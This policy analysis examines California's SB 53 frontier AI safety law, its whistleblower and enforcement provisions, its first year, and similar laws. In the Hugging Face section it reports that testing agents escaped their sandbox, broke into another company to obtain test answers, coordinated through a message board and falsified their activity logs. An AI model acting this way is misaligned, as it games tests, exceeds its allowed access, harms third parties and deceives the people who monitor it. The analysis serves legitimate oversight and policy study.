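The criticism of who qualifies for protection is much stronger. Earlier drafts covered contractors, and the Public Press noted that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railroads do so too. The September amendments removed them, so the law does not protect contract auditors or contract red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. AI companies often use contractors for such work, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. California's general whistleblower law does not protect them either, because it covers only employees.

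Employees outside the safety team can use the general whistleblower law to report violations of SB 53. But that law covers only suspected lawbreaking, so neither statute protects an engineer outside the team who reports a serious danger that breaks no law. This gap is also a reason to reject the trade groups' claim that existing law made special protections for AI workers unnecessary.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which sponsored the bill, defended the narrower definition to the Public Press. He said that wider protection would let more people abuse it and that AI companies feared for their trade secrets. That is a weak reason to exclude contractors, because the law protects only reports to officials and within the company, not publication. A law modeled on SB 53 should protect anyone who does safety work, whether or not they are employees.

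Employees who qualify get strong protections. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can temporarily block the punishment on a showing of reasonable cause, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. A large frontier developer must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report.

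Out of Control called this a "layoff shield", arguing that an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and block the decision for months. It proposed requiring initial evidence of a link between the report and the dismissal, and a bond or payment of the other side's costs to deter bad-faith claims. The law already lets a company dismiss someone for conduct unrelated to the claim, but that may not help when the parties dispute the reason for the dismissal. Requiring initial evidence seems reasonable, but a bond would also deter honest employees, especially those who have just lost their salary.

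The newsletter also warned that quarterly reports to the board would give lawyers evidence that directors knew of a problem, which would encourage companies to write documents that protect them legally instead of improving safety. It suggested sending the reports to an audit or ethics committee and protecting them from use in other lawsuits. Using a committee is sensible for routine complaints, but shielding the reports from lawsuits would be a mistake in a law that relies heavily on the courts to hold developers responsible.

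### Enforcement

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or does not follow its own framework. Employees can sue over retaliation themselves.

New York's legislature originally chose maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue, and much less for the leading companies. The number of violations could therefore matter more than the maximum for each one, but SB 53 does not specify whether a company that ignores its framework for six months has committed one violation or many. A law modeled on SB 53 could settle this by setting a daily penalty for continuing breaches.

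The 60-day correction period the trade groups requested would make sense for a missing contact address, but not for an unreported incident or a skipped safety test.

SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. A September amendment exempted statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law. The exemption does not excuse a missed report or a breach of the framework.

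SB 53 imposes duties on smaller frontier developers but sets no penalty for breaching them. A small developer that failed to report a deadly loss of control over its model would break the law, but the Attorney General could not fine it under SB 53. If the legislature wanted to spare small companies, it could have set a lower maximum fine for them.

### Three invented developers

Suppose that Alder had $600 million in revenue last year and trained a model with 2×10^26 operations. Birch used the same amount of computation but had $200 million in revenue. Cedar has no product or revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI research over the past three years. None of the three companies has affiliates. SB 53 does not consider research spending, so Cedar's obligations depend on its computation. If Cedar has not started training a model meant to exceed 10^26 operations, it has no obligations under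 the law. The table assumes that Cedar has started training such a model.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | No | No |
| Transparency report | Yes, with risk summaries | Yes, basic facts only | Not until it releases a model |
| Internal-use risk summaries to OES | Yes | No | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
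| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, with an anonymous channel | Yes | Yes |
| Civil penalties under SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |
| Framework under Ball's spending threshold | Only if it spent $1 billion on AI research over 36 months | Only if it spent $1 billion on AI research over 36 months | Yes |

Cedar could run an extremely capable model inside the company for years, and California might learn nothing about it unless a critical safety incident occurred or an employee came forward. Ball's threshold would make Cedar publish a plan. But SB 53 would cover Alder, while Ball's threshold could miss it if it had trained its model cheaply. A law could cover both companies by applying the heavier duties to any frontier developer that passes either threshold. Birch would still avoid those duties if it had spent less than $1 billion, even though its model took as much computation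 as Alder's and might be just as dangerous.

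## The law's first year and its copies

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and eleven months later outsiders still cannot easily tell how well developers comply. Each developer posts its framework on its own website, and the law does not require any state agency to keep a list. OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, predates the law, while Anthropic published a separate compliance framework shortly before the law took effect. At a hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local.

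The public knows even less about incident reports. The law exempts them from public records requests, according to the official summary in GovBuddy's copy of the text, and OES does not have to send the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 2027. Incidents may therefore have occurred without the public hearing of them.

Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces the law, spent part of the year expanding his office's capacity. He described a new AI accountability program in Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). His office was then investigating Elon Musk's company xAI over sexualized images of real people, a matter unrelated to SB 53.

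### The first complaint

In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, according to its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own framework. The framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI had apparently released a new model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that they were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, and that its tests suggested the new model could not. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s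 new AI safety law*, reported that the company admitted the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. The company also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That seems right to me, especially since SB 53 makes it easy for a developer to revise its framework.

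The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. This dispute moved Ball toward independent verification, and it exposed a practical weakness in letting companies write their own rules. A developer that fears penalties has a reason to write a vague framework, because a vague one is harder to break. A state copying the law could require developers to state in advance which test result triggers which safeguard, while letting them choose both the tests and the safeguards.

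### The Hugging Face incident

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps without supervision, inside a sandbox, an environment meant to have no route to the internet. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected the sandbox to the outside. Once online, they reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in to get them.

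Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other notes, and some 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They had also falsified parts of their activity logs.

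The state says OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident clearly do not fit. The agents were after test answers, not model weights. OpenAI lost control of them, but that is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. No reported damage was close to catastrophic.

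The fourth category, a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, is a much closer fit. An agent that falsifies its own logs would seem to be deceiving the company that monitors it. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation overstates the exclusion.

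The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. OES could reasonably answer that cheating on a test is very different from causing mass casualties. I think there was still a respectable case for requiring a report, and the findings about the logs, which came out later that month, after Snow spoke, strengthened it. SB 53 gives outsiders no way to get a ruling on the question.

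It is less clear how much a report would have achieved. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part within days, well inside the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. A wider reporting duty would have mattered more for events that were not yet public. Mission Local reported that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed cases in which their systems gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. SB 53 did not cover these events either.

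*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators narrowed the reporting duty after the technology industry lobbied them.

The METR and Redwood investigation also shows the limits of verification that depends on a developer's consent. OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. An auditor with a legal mandate would presumably have examined those questions first.

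### How Wiener and Newsom responded

In July, Wiener defended SB 53 to KQED as meaningful and pointed out that it had to be a bill the governor would sign, though he did not regard the work as finished. In September, he told Mission Local that critics had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". He also said he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because that bill would have required reports of autonomous behavior that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

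OES defended the threshold, saying that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That principle is fair, but it doesn't explain why a developer that loses control of hundreds of agents shouldn't have to tell the state. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, replied to questions about the SB 1047 veto by pointing to SB 53, which she said "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

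### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large.

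The complaint calls the attack the foreseeable result of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, failed to follow its internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

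OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI took such behavior seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The suit gives some support to Ball's view that general law can deal with careless developers. Bonta did not need an AI statute to argue that a company should not "build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". The allegations about broken policies and misleading assurances also show that a company's published commitments can become evidence against it. If the policies OpenAI allegedly ignored include its SB 53 framework, the same conduct would also breach SB 53, whether or not the incident was reportable.

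But the suit also shows what the state could not learn through SB 53. The figure of 80 incidents came from an investigation that began after a public attack. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The public also cannot tell whether OpenAI's confidential risk summaries to OES warned of anything like this.

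### California's follow-up measures

In September, Newsom issued executive order N-9-26. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order convened four outside experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws and to consider how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model. It also directed agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the new laws on verification organizations and auditors.

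In February, Wiener predicted that third-party audits might return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*. They began to return under the current governor, but the two laws mainly organize the supply of auditors. The proposal to require developers to use auditors came in the recommendations of 18 November.

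Those recommendations go well beyond disclosure. Besides the mandatory verification and state safety standards already described, the Governor of California's announcement lists these proposals:

- Companies would need independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

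The announcement says the baseline standards should apply to all AI companies. Taken literally, that would drop SB 53's focus on a few large developers.

The events of 2026 support some of these proposals better than others. The case for wider incident reporting is very strong, and so is the case for verification, given how much OpenAI was able to keep out of the METR and Redwood investigation. An emergency shutdown power would have done little in July, because OpenAI says it did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. As for safety standards, the incident showed that OpenAI had built a poor sandbox, but not that state officials would know how to specify a better one, so Ball's main objection still holds.

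The recommendations also bear on his fear that a duty to describe safety practices would grow into a duty to adopt particular ones. California's government proposed that change less than a year after SB 53 took effect, though it was responding to real incidents, and OpenAI had by then called for a stronger SB 53. A state that wants to require only disclosure should expect similar pressure after the next serious incident. The recommendations are still only proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor and the legislature will decide what to do with them.

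The Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, *Trust but Verify*, came out eight days before the recommendations and is more cautious. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, and write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They focus on the decisions California must make in applying the law, such as which companies it covers, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

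The guide comes from people close to the law and the industry. Ball served on its advisory group before he joined OpenAI. Cuéllar, who had helped lead Newsom's working group, co-wrote the guide and now works at Anthropic, and another writer has moved to OES. They are well informed, but the guide overstates one aspect of SB 53 by describing the approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims. The enacted law gives officials little power to do so, as Bonta's struggle to get documents from OpenAI shows.

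### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed laws inspired by SB 53. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

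| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the main duties | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Mandatory outside audit | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
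| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The shorter deadline is an improvement, since a first report needs few details, but it helps only with events that the law's definition covers. The new office may matter more because it gives one group of officials the job of understanding frontier developers, whereas California divides that work between an emergency agency and the Attorney General.

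Illinois went further on verification by requiring annual audits by law. These will be the first real test of whether enough qualified auditors exist and whether audits turn into the box-ticking that Ball once feared.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and concludes that mandated transparency is "the right starting point" because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute is a conservative think tank, so its support suggests that such a law can appeal to people generally wary of regulation. But New York's law is not yet in force and the Illinois law is only five months old, so nearly all the evidence about how such laws work still comes from California.

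### The federal position

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* reported that a draft had singled out SB 53 as a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law". The draft would have cut funding to states with laws like it. The signed order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal broadband money.

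However, an executive order can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can displace one, and California officials were still applying SB 53 in August 2026. Other states also kept copying the law after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month the order was issued, and Illinois followed in July. The main risk for a state considering a similar law is therefore the cost of a lawsuit and perhaps the loss of some federal money.

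In Congress the debate has moved past disclosure. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* compares three proposals, none of which has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up government evaluations of frontier models, and let the government block dangerous ones. SB 53 provides for none of this. The proposals differ mainly in how much control they would give the government:

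- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the closest of the three to SB 53 in that respect.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff of California, would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

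The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would apply to a case like the Hugging Face one, where the victim was another company and the developer had not intended the attack. The power to block a model would also answer the objection that SB 53 lets the government learn of an imminent danger but not act on it.

None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas Ball's draft would have suspended many state disclosure rules for three years. Under any of the three, a state that copied SB 53 could keep provisions stricter than the federal ones, though some of its paperwork would be redundant if a federal regulator tested models itself. Congress may not act soon. Barmann noted that a comprehensive AI bill had still not passed by mid-November, despite support from both OpenAI and Anthropic.
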